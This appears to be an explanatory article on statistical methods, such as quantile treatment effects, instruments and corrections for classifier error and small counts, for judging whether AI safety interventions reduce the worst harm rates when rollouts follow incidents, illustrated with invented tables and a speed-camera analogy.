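# Measuring how safety interventions change the worst AI harm rates when rollouts follow incidents

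## What does it mean for a safety intervention to change the tail of harm?

Deployed AI models are those that people outside the laboratory use, such as the models behind OpenAI's ChatGPT. A small share of their outputs are harmful, such as dangerous encouragement to someone in a crisis or help with a weapon. Developers try to reduce these outputs with changes called safety interventions. They often make these changes because harm has just risen, so comparing harm before and after a change does not show its effect. Econometricians face the same problem when they study job training or savings plans. Two families of their methods, control functions and instrumental quantile methods, estimate how a treatment changes a whole distribution of outcomes, including its worst end. No published study seems to have applied either one to the logs of a deployed AI model. Whether they could work there depends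 first on what they would be estimating.

A developer can retrain the model to make it safer. OpenAI's *Helping people when they need it most* (2025) reports that GPT-5 cut poor responses in mental health emergencies by more than 25% compared with the older GPT-4o. A developer can also add a filter, and the same post describes classifiers (programs that label text) that block responses that break the rules. Another option is to reroute conversations. In *Building more helpful ChatGPT experiences for everyone*, published a week later, OpenAI promised to send sensitive conversations to reasoning models, which work through a problem before they answer. A developer can also restrict a feature. According to Deccan Chronicle's *OpenAI To Limit Weapons Information For Teens on ChatGPT in Violence-Prevention Push* (2026), OpenAI is limiting what ChatGPT tells teenagers about weapons and will let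 the chatbot end chats in which someone seems to fixate on violence.

A figure like "more than 25%" is one number for a whole deployment. To see where harm occurs, an analyst has to divide the record into smaller units, or cells, such as one product in one region in one week. A cell's harm rate is its harmful outputs divided by all its outputs, usually given per 100,000 messages. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues) uses nearly the same measure for 20 kinds of misbehaviour in ChatGPT traffic, but pools each deployment instead of splitting it into cells. In that paper, a language model decides which replies count as misbehaviour. The tail is the set of cells with the highest harm rates.

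### Two harm rates for every cell

Every cell has two potential outcomes: its harm rate without the intervention, $Y_0$, and its harm rate with it, $Y_1$. The effect on the cell is $Y_1 - Y_0$, which nobody can observe because a given product in a given region in a given week either had the filter or did not. The statistician Paul Holland called this the "fundamental problem of causal inference", as Athey and Imbens (2016) note in *The Econometrics of Randomized Experiments*. The notation also assumes that a cell's rate depends only on its own coverage, which is false if users blocked by a filter in one product take the same request to another.

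The table below lists the potential outcomes of ten invented cells with equal traffic, side by side, for two interventions. No real log could contain all of these outcomes.

| Cell | No intervention | With a filter | With a retrained model |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 5 | 60 |
| B | 12 | 6 | 100 |
| C | 14 | 7 | 7 |
| D | 16 | 8 | 8 |
| E | 18 | 9 | 9 |
| F | 20 | 10 | 10 |
| G | 24 | 12 | 12 |
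| H | 26 | 13 | 13 |
| I | 60 | 60 | 5 |
| J | 100 | 100 | 6 |
| Mean | 30 | 23 | 23 |

*Harmful outputs per 100,000 messages.*

The filter halves the harm rate in eight cells but doesn't change it in cells I and J. The mean falls 23%, from 30 to 23, so a developer who watched only the mean would call the filter a success.

To describe the rest of the picture one needs the distribution function. $F_0(y)$ is the share of cells whose harm rate would be at most $y$ without the intervention, and $F_1(y)$ is the same share with it. Eight of the ten cells have a rate of 26 or less without the filter, so $F_0(26) = 0.8$. The quantile function runs the other way: $F_0^{-1}(q)$ is the lowest rate that at least a share $q$ of cells do not exceed. The quantile treatment effect at $q$ is the difference

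$$F_1^{-1}(q) - F_0^{-1}(q).$$

At the median, $q = 0.5$, the filter's effect is $9 - 18 = -9$. At $q = 0.9$ it is $60 - 60 = 0$. On a graph of the two distribution functions, the effect at $q$ is the horizontal gap between the curves at height $q$, as *Causal Inference for Quantile Treatment Effects* (2021) explains. *Quantile Models with Endogeneity* (Chernozhukov and Hansen, 2013) traces the idea to two 1974 papers, one by Lehmann and one by Doksum.

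Real treatments act unevenly along a distribution. Athey and Imbens reanalyse an experiment that randomly assigned 185 of 445 people to a job-training programme. Afterwards, the trained group earned about $1,790 more on average. The quantile treatment effect was zero at the 0.1 quantile (about 30% of the sample earned nothing), $1,040 at the median and $2,780 at the 0.9 quantile. The estimate at the 0.9 quantile is imprecise, with a standard error of $1,970.

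### Why the two worst cells might matter most

Cells I and J produce 53% of all harmful outputs in the table before the filter and 70% after it. If every harmful output is equally likely to turn into a public incident, the next incident is more likely to come from those two cells than from the other eight combined. High traffic makes this worse. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) points out that at billions of queries a day, even rare worst-case outputs will occur. Cell J covers one product in one region, and its rate is one harmful output per thousand messages, so a million messages a week would produce a thousand harmful outputs.

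An intervention might also work everywhere except where harm is worst. OpenAI wrote in its August 2025 post that its safeguards work better in common, short exchanges, and that parts of the safety training may degrade as a conversation grows very long. The harm rate in a cell full of long conversations could therefore stay the same while the rates in neighbouring cells fell. OpenAI has since built interventions for such cases, which it calls "uncommon, but critically important to get right". *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) describes one that uses short notes to carry warning signs from one conversation into the next. In OpenAI's internal tests of long conversations, safe responses improved by 50% for suicide and self-harm but by only 16% for harm to others. Those tests simulate high-risk situations, so the percentages don't measure changes in the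 harm rate in deployment.

A cap on the mean gives little protection here. Entesari and Fazlyab (2026), in *Beyond Average Safety*, prove this with a construction that applies directly to cells. If 1% of cells have a harm rate of 1,000 per 100,000 and the rest have zero, the mean is only 10 per 100,000. They also report a measured case that closely resembles the filter column. They ran a small open model, Qwen-3.5-4B, on 700 harmful prompts before and after safety training, and had a classifier give each response a probability of being harmful. The share of responses above the classifier's cutoff fell from 0.430 to 0.350, and the median probability fell from 0.365 to 0.296. The 0.75 quantile fell slightly, from 0.531 to 0.504, but the 0.9 quantile rose from 0.707 to 0.738 and the 0.99 quantile rose from 0.938 to 0.961.

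That result comes from one training run, and the 0.99 quantile of 700 prompts depends on about seven of them. The pattern did not repeat in the other two models tested, Qwen-3.5-9B and Llama-3.1-8B, where the same safety training raised the flagged share. The 0.9 quantile also rose on the Qwen model, and the median also rose on the Llama model.

The mean and the tail often move together. *SHARP* (Abhishek, Bandopadhyay and Erickson, 2026) scored eleven models on 901 socially sensitive prompts. Ranking those models by mean risk gives almost the same order as ranking them by average risk on the worst 5% of prompts, with only one neighbouring pair changing places, although the paper argues that averages conceal worst-case harm. Because this compares different models rather than one deployment with and without a filter, it does not settle how often interventions miss the tail. It does suggest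 that the ten-cell pattern should be tested for rather than assumed.

### A worse quantile and a worse cell are different things

The retrained model's column, the last in the table, contains the same ten numbers as the filter's column in a different order. Both interventions therefore have a mean of 23 and identical quantile treatment effects at every $q$, including the zero at 0.9. But retraining lowered cell J from 100 to 6 and raised cell B from 12 to 100. This could happen if the new training fixed a companion product but introduced a weakness in a translation tool.

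So "the 0.9 quantile did not change" and "the worst cells did not change" are separate claims. The change in a quantile matches the change for the cells that used to sit there only if cells keep their ranks, which Athey and Imbens write as $Y_1 = F_1^{-1}(F_0(Y_0))$. Chernozhukov, Hansen and Wüthrich (2020), in *Instrumental Variable Quantile Regression*, give the everyday version: people who earn a lot without a training programme still earn a lot, relative to others, after it. (Some estimators need only a looser condition, rank similarity, which Han and Xu (2025), in *On Quantile Treatment Effects, Rank Similarity, and Variation of Instrumental Variables*, still consider restrictive.)

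Averages avoid this problem because the mean of the ten cell-level effects equals the difference between the means, which is −7 for both the filter and the retrained model. As *Causal Inference on Distribution Functions* (2021) stresses, a quantile of the effects need not equal the difference between the quantiles. For the retrained model, the 0.9 quantile of the cell-level effects is +50, while the quantile treatment effect at 0.9 is zero.

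How much this matters depends on the decision. A developer that must switch an intervention on everywhere or nowhere, and does not care which cells are the bad ones, needs only the two sorted lists. Athey and Imbens argue the same for policy makers in general, and add that even a very large randomised experiment can reveal only the two lists, not how their entries pair up. They allow for exceptions, such as legal settings, where the effect on a particular unit matters. Similarly, a developer that has promised a regulator to fix the product in cell J cannot tell from a quantile treatment effect whether it has kept the promise.

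### Endogenous timing and instruments

A real log contains only one potential outcome per cell, and the rollout date determines which one. If rollout dates were unrelated to harm, the covered cells could represent one column of the table and the uncovered cells the other. Rollout timing is endogenous when it depends on causes of harm that the analyst does not observe.

The events of August 2025 show how this can happen. Gizmodo's *OpenAI Admits Safety Controls ‘Degrade,’ As Wrongful Death Lawsuit Grabs Headlines* reported that Maria and Matt Raine blamed ChatGPT for assisting in the suicide of their 16-year-old son, Adam. OpenAI said in a post that week that it had planned to write after its next major update, but "recent heartbreaking cases" had persuaded it to publish at once. The post also said parental controls would come soon, and a week later the company promised them within a month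 and announced the rerouting. OpenAI said the work was already under way, so the cases clearly affected the timing of the announcements but may not have affected the timing of the rollouts. If they did affect the rollouts, whatever raised harm that summer also raised safeguard coverage, and comparing covered with uncovered weeks mixes the effect of the safeguards with the effect of that hidden cause. Part of any later fall in harm might have happened anyway, since extreme values tend to be less extreme at the next measurement (regression to the mean). Chernozhukov and colleagues make the general point that ordinary quantile regression does not estimate the quantile treatment effect when treatment responds to potential outcomes.

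An instrument is a way around this. It shifts how much of a cell's traffic the intervention covers, is unrelated to the hidden causes of harm, and affects harm only through that coverage. Suppose a safeguard ships inside a new version of a phone app, and the app store's review queue holds the update for three days in some regions and ten in others. If the length of the queue is unrelated to how troubled a region's conversations were that week, the regions that waited ten days show what the others would have looked like without the safeguard for the extra week. The queue is no longer a valid instrument if the same app version also brings a redesigned home screen that changes what people use the chatbot for, because the delay would then also affect harm through the redesign.

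### Why harm rates go on a log scale

Harm rates vary by factors of ten or more, so ratios describe them better than differences do. Williams and colleagues compare rates this way, reporting their largest miss for GPT-5.4, a forecast of 1.7 per 100,000 for a behaviour that occurred at 35.2, as a factor of 21. Many interventions plausibly change harm rates by a ratio too, since a filter that catches half of all harmful outputs halves low and high rates alike. In the table, the filter's effect measured as a difference ranges from −5 in cell A to −13 in cell H. In log10 units, it is −0.30 in all eight cells where the filter works and zero in I and J.

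From here on, $Y$ stands for the log10 of a harm rate. A difference $d$ in log10 units is a change of $100 \times (10^{d} - 1)$ percent, so $d = -0.30$ is a fall of about 50%. Taking logs keeps every cell in the same order, so the log of the 0.9 quantile is the 0.9 quantile of the logs. However, the average of the log rates is not the log of the average rate.

Many cells will contain no harmful outputs, and the logarithm of zero is undefined. Williams and colleagues therefore replace the raw rate $K/N$ with $(K + \tfrac{1}{2})/(N + 1)$, where $K$ counts harmful outputs and $N$ all outputs. For a cell with 100,000 messages and no harm, this gives about 0.5 per 100,000, which causes little distortion. For a cell with 100 messages and no harm, it gives 495 per 100,000, nearly five times the worst rate in the table. Studying the tail on a log scale therefore requires a minimum amount of traffic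 per cell, or the cells with the least traffic will appear to have the highest harm rates.

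## What do deployment logs record about rare harms?

A deployment log holds conversations, dates and model versions. To get a harm rate from it, a developer samples conversations, grades them with a classifier, and divides the estimated number of harmful outputs by the traffic. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling* (Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues, 2026) describes such a system at Pinterest, an image-sharing site, which estimates each day what share of views went to posts that broke a policy. A purely random sample would contain few violations, so the system favours posts that have many views and a high score from an existing risk model. A language model labels the sample, and the system then gives less weight to the posts that the sampling favoured. Using the risk scores put 6 to 11 times as many violations in the sample without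 biasing the estimate.

Pinterest reuses the same sample for breakdowns by country or by part of the site, which are much like cells. One policy area gets 50,000 labels a day, enough to detect a 6% change in the site-wide rate from one week to the next. But if a week's labels were split evenly among 1,000 cells, each cell would get only 350. If one output in 10,000 is harmful, about 97% of cells would have no harmful outputs in a random sample of that size. Studying the tail across cells therefore takes far more labels than measuring a single overall rate.

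### Four distributions with different tails

Even if every reply were graded perfectly, "the tail of harm" could refer to several distributions. One is the distribution, across queries, of the probability that a reply is harmful. A language model picks its words partly at random, so the same query can get a safe reply once and a harmful one the next time. A developer can use the queries with the highest probabilities to see which requests its safety training handles worst. A log usually holds one reply per query, so researchers estimate these probabilities by sampling many more replies to each query.

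Harm also varies across users. *@Grok Put Her in a Bunny Suit* (2026) examines requests for images from Grok, the chatbot on the social network X. Of 19,998 users who made such a request, 839 (4.2%) had at least one confirmed case of an intimate image made without the subject's consent. Nine users accounted for 20.3% of the 1,526 cases. The distribution across users shows whether restricting a few accounts would help. A cell's rate does not show this, because 20 harmful outputs produce the same rate whether one user or 20 users received them.

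The distribution of severity across incidents shows how bad the worst single events are. *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (2026) rates incidents involving autonomous vehicles from 2014 to 2025, classing 96% as negligible or minor and only three as "Substantial". The number of incidents had levelled off, but the severity-weighted series showed a weak upward trend (p = 0.078), so incidents may be getting more severe without becoming more frequent. *Measuring AI harms with multidimensional Lorenz Zonoids* (2026) treats the severity ratings in the MIT AI Incident Tracker as ordinal, meaning that they rank incidents without fixing how far apart the ranks are. Quantile treatment effects are awkward to use with such ratings because they subtract one quantile from another, and the difference has no clear meaning on an ordinal scale.

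The distribution of harm rates across cells, each covering one product in one region for one week, shows whether an intervention reduced harm where harm was most common. Developers can switch interventions on by product, region and date, so coverage varies between cells, and control functions and instrumental quantile methods need that variation. Calculating a cell's rate also requires only counts, without the linking of each person's conversations that a per-user rate would need. The cell is therefore the natural unit for studying a rollout, although cell rates don't show who was harmed or how badly.

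### What OpenAI and Anthropic have measured

OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimates that about 0.07% of users active in a given week show possible signs of psychosis or mania, and that 0.15% have conversations with explicit indicators of suicidal planning or intent. Both percentages describe users' distress, so they include people whom ChatGPT answered well. The rates also depend on whether users or messages are counted. Signs of psychosis or mania appear in only 0.01% of messages, a seventh of the rate per user, since one such message in a week can be enough to count a user.

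OpenAI reports harmful replies separately, and only as relative changes. Compared with the GPT-5 version of 15 August 2025, replies that fell short of its guidelines became 65% less common both in challenging mental health conversations and in those about self-harm and suicide. They became about 80% less common in conversations involving emotional reliance on AI. The underlying rates could be very low. For example, if a tenth of replies to messages with signs of psychosis or mania had fallen short, the harm rate would have been 1 per 100,000 messages, and a 65% cut would bring it to 0.35 per 100,000.

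On OpenAI's hard test conversations, the failure rate fell by 89% for mental health (from 73% to 8%), 61% for suicide and self-harm (from 23% to 9%), and 94% for emotional reliance (from 50% to 3%). These declines did not closely match the changes in real traffic. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) says the company built the tests around cases that existing models handled badly, so the older model's scores were low partly by design.

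The figures from real traffic cannot isolate the effect of any one intervention, because OpenAI retrained the default model and also expanded access to crisis hotlines, rerouted sensitive conversations to safer models and added reminders to take breaks. The definition of a poor reply is also uncertain, since clinicians who rated the same replies agreed only 71% to 77% of the time.

Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, has published absolute rates from a study of 1.5 million Claude.ai conversations held from 12 to 19 December 2025. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) measured "disempowerment potential", the risk that a conversation leaves someone with false beliefs, or with judgements or actions that do not fit their own values. A small model, Claude Haiku 4.5, screened out irrelevant conversations, and the larger Claude Opus 4.5 rated the rest from none to severe.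 Severe potential to distort a user's view of reality occurred in 0.076% of conversations, or about 1 in 1,300. Anthropic's summary of the study gives severe rates of 1 in 2,100 for value judgements and 1 in 6,000 for actions.

These rates measure potential harm, and they depend heavily on the topic. Moderate or severe potential for harm appeared in roughly 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle but in under 1% of those about software. A cell could therefore fall in the tail because of what its users discuss, even if every cell ran the same model.

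Over 95% of Opus's ratings came within one level of a human's rating. That is a loose standard for rare severe cases, because a moderate conversation rated as severe still counts as agreement. Moderate reality distortion occurred in about 1 in 245 conversations, roughly five times as often as severe. If the classifier rated 5% of those moderate conversations as severe, the errors would make up about a quarter of the conversations rated severe.

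Sharma and colleagues also looked for a trend in more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated with a thumbs up or thumbs down between late 2024 and late 2025. They used rated conversations because Anthropic keeps ordinary ones for only a limited time. Moderate or severe disempowerment potential became more common, with a sharp rise around June 2025. Topics alone cannot explain this, because the rate also rose within the riskiest topics. The rise came close to the release of Claude Sonnet 4 and Opus 4, but it took place over several months. Users may have become more willing to discuss personal problems, or more vulnerable users may have started leaving ratings. As models improved, people may also have sent fewer complaints about simple failures, which would make other kinds of conversation a larger share of the sample. Sharma and colleagues could not tell these explanations apart.

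### Why most flags can be wrong

OpenAI compares its measurement problem to screening for a rare disease, where even an accurate test can flag more healthy people than sick ones. Suppose one output in 10,000 is harmful, and a classifier flags 90% of harmful outputs (its recall) and 0.1% of harmless ones (its false-positive rate). Among a million outputs, it would flag 90 of the 100 harmful ones and about 1,000 harmless ones, so only about 8% of its flags would be correct.

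Let $\theta$ be the true harm rate, $r$ the recall and $f$ the false-positive rate. The measured rate is

$$\theta_{\text{measured}} = r\theta + f(1-\theta),$$

which comes to 109 per 100,000 in the example, against a true rate of 10. An intervention that halved true harm would lower the measured rate only to 104.5, a fall of about 4%.

False positives can also put cells in the tail that don't belong there. A crime-fiction writing product might contain many harmless passages that resemble threats, giving it a false-positive rate of 0.3%. Its measured harm rate would then be 309 per 100,000, nearly three times that of the other cells, even though its true rate is no higher.

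Solving the equation for $\theta$ gives a correction that Rogan and Gladen published in 1978:

$$\theta = \frac{\theta_{\text{measured}} - f}{r - f}.$$

The correction requires a very precise value of $f$ when harm is rare. A developer who estimated $f$ as 0.09% instead of 0.1% would get a harm rate of 21 per 100,000, twice the true rate, and an estimate of 0.11% would give a negative rate. To estimate $f$ to within 0.01 percentage points with 95% confidence, reviewers would have to check about 380,000 harmless outputs. Dobi and colleagues therefore design their labelling prompts mainly to reduce false positives. When measured harm rises suddenly, they also relabel the same sample and send the most influential cases to experts before trusting the increase.

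### Why small counts widen the tail

Perfect grading would still leave the noise that comes from small counts. Imagine 1,000 cells that each have 20,000 graded outputs and a true harm rate of 10 per 100,000. Each cell expects two harmful outputs. If harmful outputs occur independently, the counts follow a Poisson distribution, and the probability of five or more is

$$1 - e^{-2}\left(1 + 2 + 2 + \tfrac{4}{3} + \tfrac{2}{3}\right) \approx 0.053.$$

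Suppose 1,000 cells each contain 20,000 outputs and have the same true rate of harmful outputs, 10 per 100,000. About 135 cells will show no harmful outputs, and about 53 will show five or more. The 0.99 quantile of the observed counts is six, or 30 per 100,000, which is three times the true rate.

The noise also distorts the estimated effect of an intervention. Suppose a new filter halves the true rate in every cell, reducing the expected number of harmful outputs per cell from two to one. The median count also falls from two to one, a drop of 50%, but the 0.99 quantile falls from six to four, or only 33%. An analyst could easily mistake this for the filter working less well where harm is worst. With 100 times as many graded outputs, the expected count before the filter would be 200 per cell, and the observed 0.99 quantile would be only about 17% too high.

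Real counts probably vary more than this, because one persistent user can produce many harmful outputs in the same cell. *Incident-Data Robustness Analysis of the OWASP Top 10 for LLM Applications (2026)* fits a model that allows for extra variation and classifier error, but uses it to rank types of security incident, not to compare quantiles.

### Recovering the true distribution

When each cell has plenty of data, an analyst can estimate how much noise has widened the distribution and subtract the excess. Jochmans and Weidner (2018), in *Inference on a Distribution from Noisy Draws*, derive the leading error. If the true values are normally distributed with mean $\eta$ and variance $\psi^2$, and the noise has variance $s^2$, then an observed quantile overstates the true quantile $q$ by about

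$$\frac{s^2}{2\psi^2}(q - \eta).$$

When the noise variance is one fifth of the true variance, the measured distance from the mean to the 0.99 quantile is about 10% too large.

One correction splits each cell's data in half. Each half has twice the noise variance of the full data, so its quantiles have about twice the bias. Doubling the full-data quantile and subtracting the average of the two half-data quantiles cancels most of the bias. *Quantiles of Heterogeneous Coefficients in Observed Populations* (2026) gives a newer correction of this kind, with confidence intervals. Such methods assume the noise is fairly small, so they work better for cells with hundreds of expected harmful outputs than for cells with two.

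*Maximum Likelihood Estimation for Learning Populations of Parameters* (Vinayak, Kong and colleagues, 2019) analyses a method for small counts that finds the distribution of true rates under which the observed counts are most probable. With $t$ trials per unit, sorting the observed rates leaves an error of order $1/\sqrt{t}$, however many units there are. Maximum likelihood reduces the error to order $1/t$ when the number of units is very large compared with $t$. *Learning Populations of Parameters* (2017) used a related method to estimate the distribution of delay probabilities across airline flights from ten or fewer observations per flight. The estimate matched the distribution calculated from more than 50 observations per flight. However, the theoretical guarantees concern the average error across the whole distribution, on a scale from 0 to 1. Most harm rates are very close to zero,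 so an estimate could meet the guarantee and still be badly wrong about the 0.99 quantile.

None of these methods deals with endogenous timing. Su (2026), in *Endogenous Quantile Regression with Measurement Error in Dependent Variable*, addresses endogeneity and noise in the outcome together. Such noise biases quantile regression, although it does not bias the slopes of an ordinary linear regression, and Su explains that it also makes the standard control-function and instrumental quantile methods fail. Su's estimator adds a model of the noise to a control function, and it greatly reduced the bias in simulations.

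It also assumes that the noise is independent of the true outcome, which is false for harm rates. On the log10 scale, the noise in a cell has a standard deviation of roughly $0.43/\sqrt{\lambda}$, where $\lambda$ is the expected number of harmful outputs. This is 0.03 when $\lambda$ is 200 and 0.10 when $\lambda$ is 20. An intervention that reduces harm therefore makes the log rate noisier in the cells it covers.

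### Cells with no recorded harm

Many cells will contain no recorded harm. Every quantile below the share of zeros is then zero (*A Bayesian Hurdle Quantile Regression Model for Citation Analysis*, 2021). If 60% of cells are empty both with and without an intervention, the median is zero in both cases and cannot show any effect, though the 0.99 quantile still can. A common fix, called jittering, adds a random number between 0 and 1 to each count so that methods for continuous data apply. When counts are small, however, most of the variation in the jittered data comes from the added noise (*Bayesian density regression for count data*, 2014).

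Two-part models instead estimate the chance of any harm separately from the number of harms when there are any. This would suit an intervention that eliminates harm in some cells and leaves others unchanged. But *A Semiparametric Quantile Single-Index Model for Zero-Inflated Outcomes* (2025) reports simulations in which a version that assumed linear effects was more biased at the upper quantiles than the semiparametric version.

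In *Generic Inference on Quantile and Quantile Effect Functions for Discrete Outcomes*, Chernozhukov, Fernandez-Val and colleagues (2016) use the counts directly to estimate the probability that a unit is at or below each possible count, then read the quantiles off the resulting distribution. They applied this method to a large randomised experiment with health insurance in Oregon and found that coverage increased doctor visits, especially in the upper tail. A Poisson regression on the same data understated both the share of people with no visits and the share with many. The method handles zeros without jittering and gives valid confidence bands, but it describes the observed counts, so it would still find a wide tail in the 1,000 identical cells.

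### When the intervention changes the measurement

These corrections become unreliable if the intervention changes how the log records harm. Suppose a developer uses one classifier both to filter outputs and to measure harm. In the earlier example, the filter would block all 1,090 flagged outputs and miss 10 harmful ones. The measured harm rate would then be zero, and the Rogan–Gladen formula could not recover the 10 missed outputs. *Catching One in Five* (2026) describes the same problem with a language model that graded AI agents handling transactions, because no reweighting of the grader's output can recover the true rate when it flags nothing. Pinterest avoids the problem by keeping its labelling model separate from the models that enforce its rules.

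Retraining can have a similar effect. If the new model's harmful replies are subtler, the classifier might catch 60% of them instead of 90%. Ignoring false positives, the measured rate would fall by a third with no change in harm. The developer might also update the classifier during retraining, and OpenAI warns that its future measurements may not be directly comparable with past ones because its tools change. *ShareChat* (2025) ran two toxicity classifiers on the same chatbot conversations, and the share with toxic replies was 3.0% under one and 5.8% under the other. The developer could restore the comparison by regrading the old conversations with the new classifier, if it still has them.

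Counts of reports are harder still to interpret. OpenAI's *Trust & transparency* page lists 126,597 child-safety reports to the US National Center for Missing & Exploited Children for January to June 2026. OpenAI's *Report on Child Safety Reporting*, which covers the first half of 2025, notes that several reports may concern the same user or the same piece of content. Better detection could also raise the number of reports even as harm fell. User reports can miss harm because people who seek out harmful material may not report it. At Pinterest, user reports correlate only weakly with the measured share of harmful views.

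An intervention can also change who uses the product. If a stricter chatbot loses a fifth of its conversations, none of them harmful, its harm rate rises by 25%. The rate falls if the users at greatest risk move to a competitor, even though the harm continues there. Replaying old conversations through the new model, as OpenAI has done, avoids this problem because the users stay the same.

An instrument cannot remove these distortions. Even if the app-store delay solves the problem of timing, a safeguard that lowers the classifier's recall does so in the same cells where it might reduce harm, so the instrument captures the change in recall along with any change in harm. Separating them requires grades from a classifier or human reviewers whose accuracy the safeguard does not affect.

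## Why does a rollout that follows an incident mislead?

Suppose a developer has solved these measurement problems and its log records every cell's harm rate correctly. If the developer introduces a filter where harm has just risen, harm will usually fall afterwards even if the filter does nothing. Part of any spike comes from temporary causes, such as a distressing news story or a trick for evading safeguards that circulates for a few days. In a real log, noise from small counts also contributes to spikes.

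### A useless filter that seems to cut harm by 73%

Let $Y_{it}$ be the log10 harm rate of cell $i$ in week $t$, and suppose that

$$Y_{it} = 1 + A_i + e_{it}.$$

The mean of 1 corresponds to 10 harmful outputs per 100,000 messages. The lasting part, $A_i$, is how far the cell's usual level lies from the mean, and it has a standard deviation of 0.3. The weekly noise, $e_{it}$, has a standard deviation of 0.4 and is independent across weeks. Both are normally distributed. The total variance is $0.3^2 + 0.4^2 = 0.25$, so in any week the cells have a standard deviation of 0.5.

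In week 1 the developer picks the worst 10% of cells. The top 10% of a normal distribution averages 1.755 standard deviations above the mean, so these cells average $1 + 1.755 \times 0.5 = 1.88$, or about 75 per 100,000.

The lasting part makes up $0.09/0.25 = 36\%$ of the variance. On average, then, 36% of a cell's distance from the mean will still be there a week later:

$$E[Y_{i2} \mid Y_{i1} = y] = 1 + 0.36\,(y - 1).$$

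The chosen cells were 0.88 log10 units above the mean, so in week 2 they will be about 0.32 above it. Their average will fall to 1.32, or about 21 per 100,000. This drop of 0.56 log10 units is a reduction of about 73%, all of it due to regression to the mean.

A filter that halved harm would appear to cut it by 86%, and one that raised harm by 50% would appear to cut it by 59%. Choosing cells on a longer record reduces the error because noise averages out, but if the developer ranked cells by their four-week average, the useless filter would still appear to cut harm by 36%.

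### Comparing covered and uncovered cells errs the other way

An analyst who distrusts the before-and-after comparison might instead compare covered with uncovered cells in week 2. The table shows each group's average log10 harm rate, with the equivalent rate per 100,000 in brackets.

| Cells | Week 1, before the filter | Week 2, after it |
|---|---|---|
| Worst 10%, covered | 1.88 (75) | 1.32 (21) |
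| Other 90%, not covered | 0.90 (8) | 0.96 (9) |

In week 2 the covered cells have more than twice the harm rate of the uncovered ones, so the useless filter now seems to cause harm. The covered cells were riskier to begin with, and 36% of their excess remains after the noise has gone. Even a filter that halved harm would leave their rate about 12% above the uncovered cells' rate.

Subtracting the uncovered cells' change from the covered cells' change does not help. The uncovered cells rise slightly because their group excludes every cell that had a bad week, and comparing the covered cells' fall with that rise increases the apparent cut from 73% to 76%. The method would work if the two groups differed only in their lasting parts, but the developer chose them partly on noise.

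### Why the tail usually suffers more than the median

Logs run for many weeks, and a cell often gets its safeguard right after its worst week. Suppose all cells have the same usual level of 10 per 100,000 and the same weekly noise as before, and the safeguard again does nothing. The developer adds the safeguard to a cell as soon as its rate passes 85 per 100,000, which happens by chance in 1% of weeks. An analyst then compares the ten weeks up to and including the trigger week with the ten weeks after it.

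| Quantile of weekly harm rates | Before | After | Apparent cut |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 (median) | 11 | 10 | 11% |
| 0.9 | 85 | 33 | 62% |
| 0.99 | 172 | 85 | 51% |

*Harmful outputs per 100,000 messages.*

The rule for starting the rollout guarantees that one week in ten before it is above 85. Afterwards, only one week in a hundred is. The trigger weeks therefore make up the whole top tenth of the earlier sample, while the median, which depends on the ordinary weeks, hardly changes. An analyst would reach the conclusion the developer hopes for, that the safeguard works best on the worst weeks.

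The pattern depends on how the analyst draws the "before" sample. In the two-week example, every covered cell, including the one at the median, was in the sample because it had a high rate. The median of the covered group falls by 69%, but its 0.99 quantile falls by only 26% because new noise in week 2 produces some extreme rates. So no single discount can correct every quantile or every rollout.

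Keeping all the cells in both weeks would avoid the problem in that example, because other cells would spike in week 2 and the distribution across all cells would stay the same at every quantile. Keeping all the cells doesn't help when a temporary cause raises harm in every cell at once and prompts a rollout everywhere, because the whole distribution falls back once the cause passes.

### What happened with speed cameras

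Road-safety researchers have dealt with this problem for decades, because authorities tend to put speed cameras where people have recently crashed. The site criteria for Britain's national camera programme included a minimum number of recent collisions. *The Effectiveness of Speed Cameras* (Allsop, 2010) notes that the period used to choose a site often overlapped with the baseline for judging the camera. The *National safety camera programme four year evaluation report*, which covers 38 areas from April 2000 to March 2004, found 42% fewer people killed or seriously injured at camera sites. That figure accounts for the long-term trend but not for how sites were chosen.

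An appendix to the evaluation corrected for selection at 216 urban sites. *If we want safer roads, we need higher standards* (Maher, 2015) reports that this reduced the estimated cut in fatal and serious collisions from 50% to 20%. A University of Liverpool announcement, *Speed cameras do reduce accidents, say researchers* (2008), gives nearly the same numbers, 50% and 19%, but describes them as a fall in accidents generally. Allsop's breakdown of the 216 sites shows that the large correction applies only to fatal and serious collisions.

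| Type of camera | All injury collisions: uncorrected | Corrected | Fatal and serious collisions: uncorrected | Corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed | 18.8% | 16.6% | 38.9% | 23.5% |
| Mobile | 26.0% | 19.4% | 51.6% | 17.6% |

*Estimated reduction at camera sites, after allowing for trend.*

Severe collisions are rarer, so chance accounts for more of the difference between sites' counts. Severe harmful outputs from a chatbot are also rare, so a developer that responds to a handful of them should expect a large correction.

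Allsop also found direct signs of the spike. Several local partnerships had records from the three years before their baseline periods, with 757 fatal or serious collisions or casualties in total. If the counts had followed the national trend, the baseline years would have had about 681. They had 910, so about a quarter of the baseline count was excess. Allsop cautions that these partnerships do not represent the country.

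The correction also varies from place to place. York and North Yorkshire Road Safety Partnership's *Road Safety Enforcement Reviews* (2025) includes a review of mobile cameras by Newcastle University statisticians. They report that casualties fell by 32% at 56 sites in Northumbria, but that the cameras accounted for only 7%. At 22 sites in North Yorkshire, casualties fell by 28% and the cameras accounted for 20%. These corrections covered trend as well as regression to the mean.

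Speed cameras still seem to reduce injury accidents. A 1997 Norwegian study of 64 cameras allowed for both problems and found 20% fewer injury accidents. *Safety effects of fixed speed cameras* (2015) examined 223 Norwegian cameras and found 22% fewer injury crashes between 100 metres before the camera and 1 kilometre past it. The overall change in the number of people killed or severely injured was not statistically significant, although the number did fall at cameras installed from 2004 onwards. The evidence is therefore weakest for deaths and severe injuries, where the uncorrected British figures had looked most impressive.

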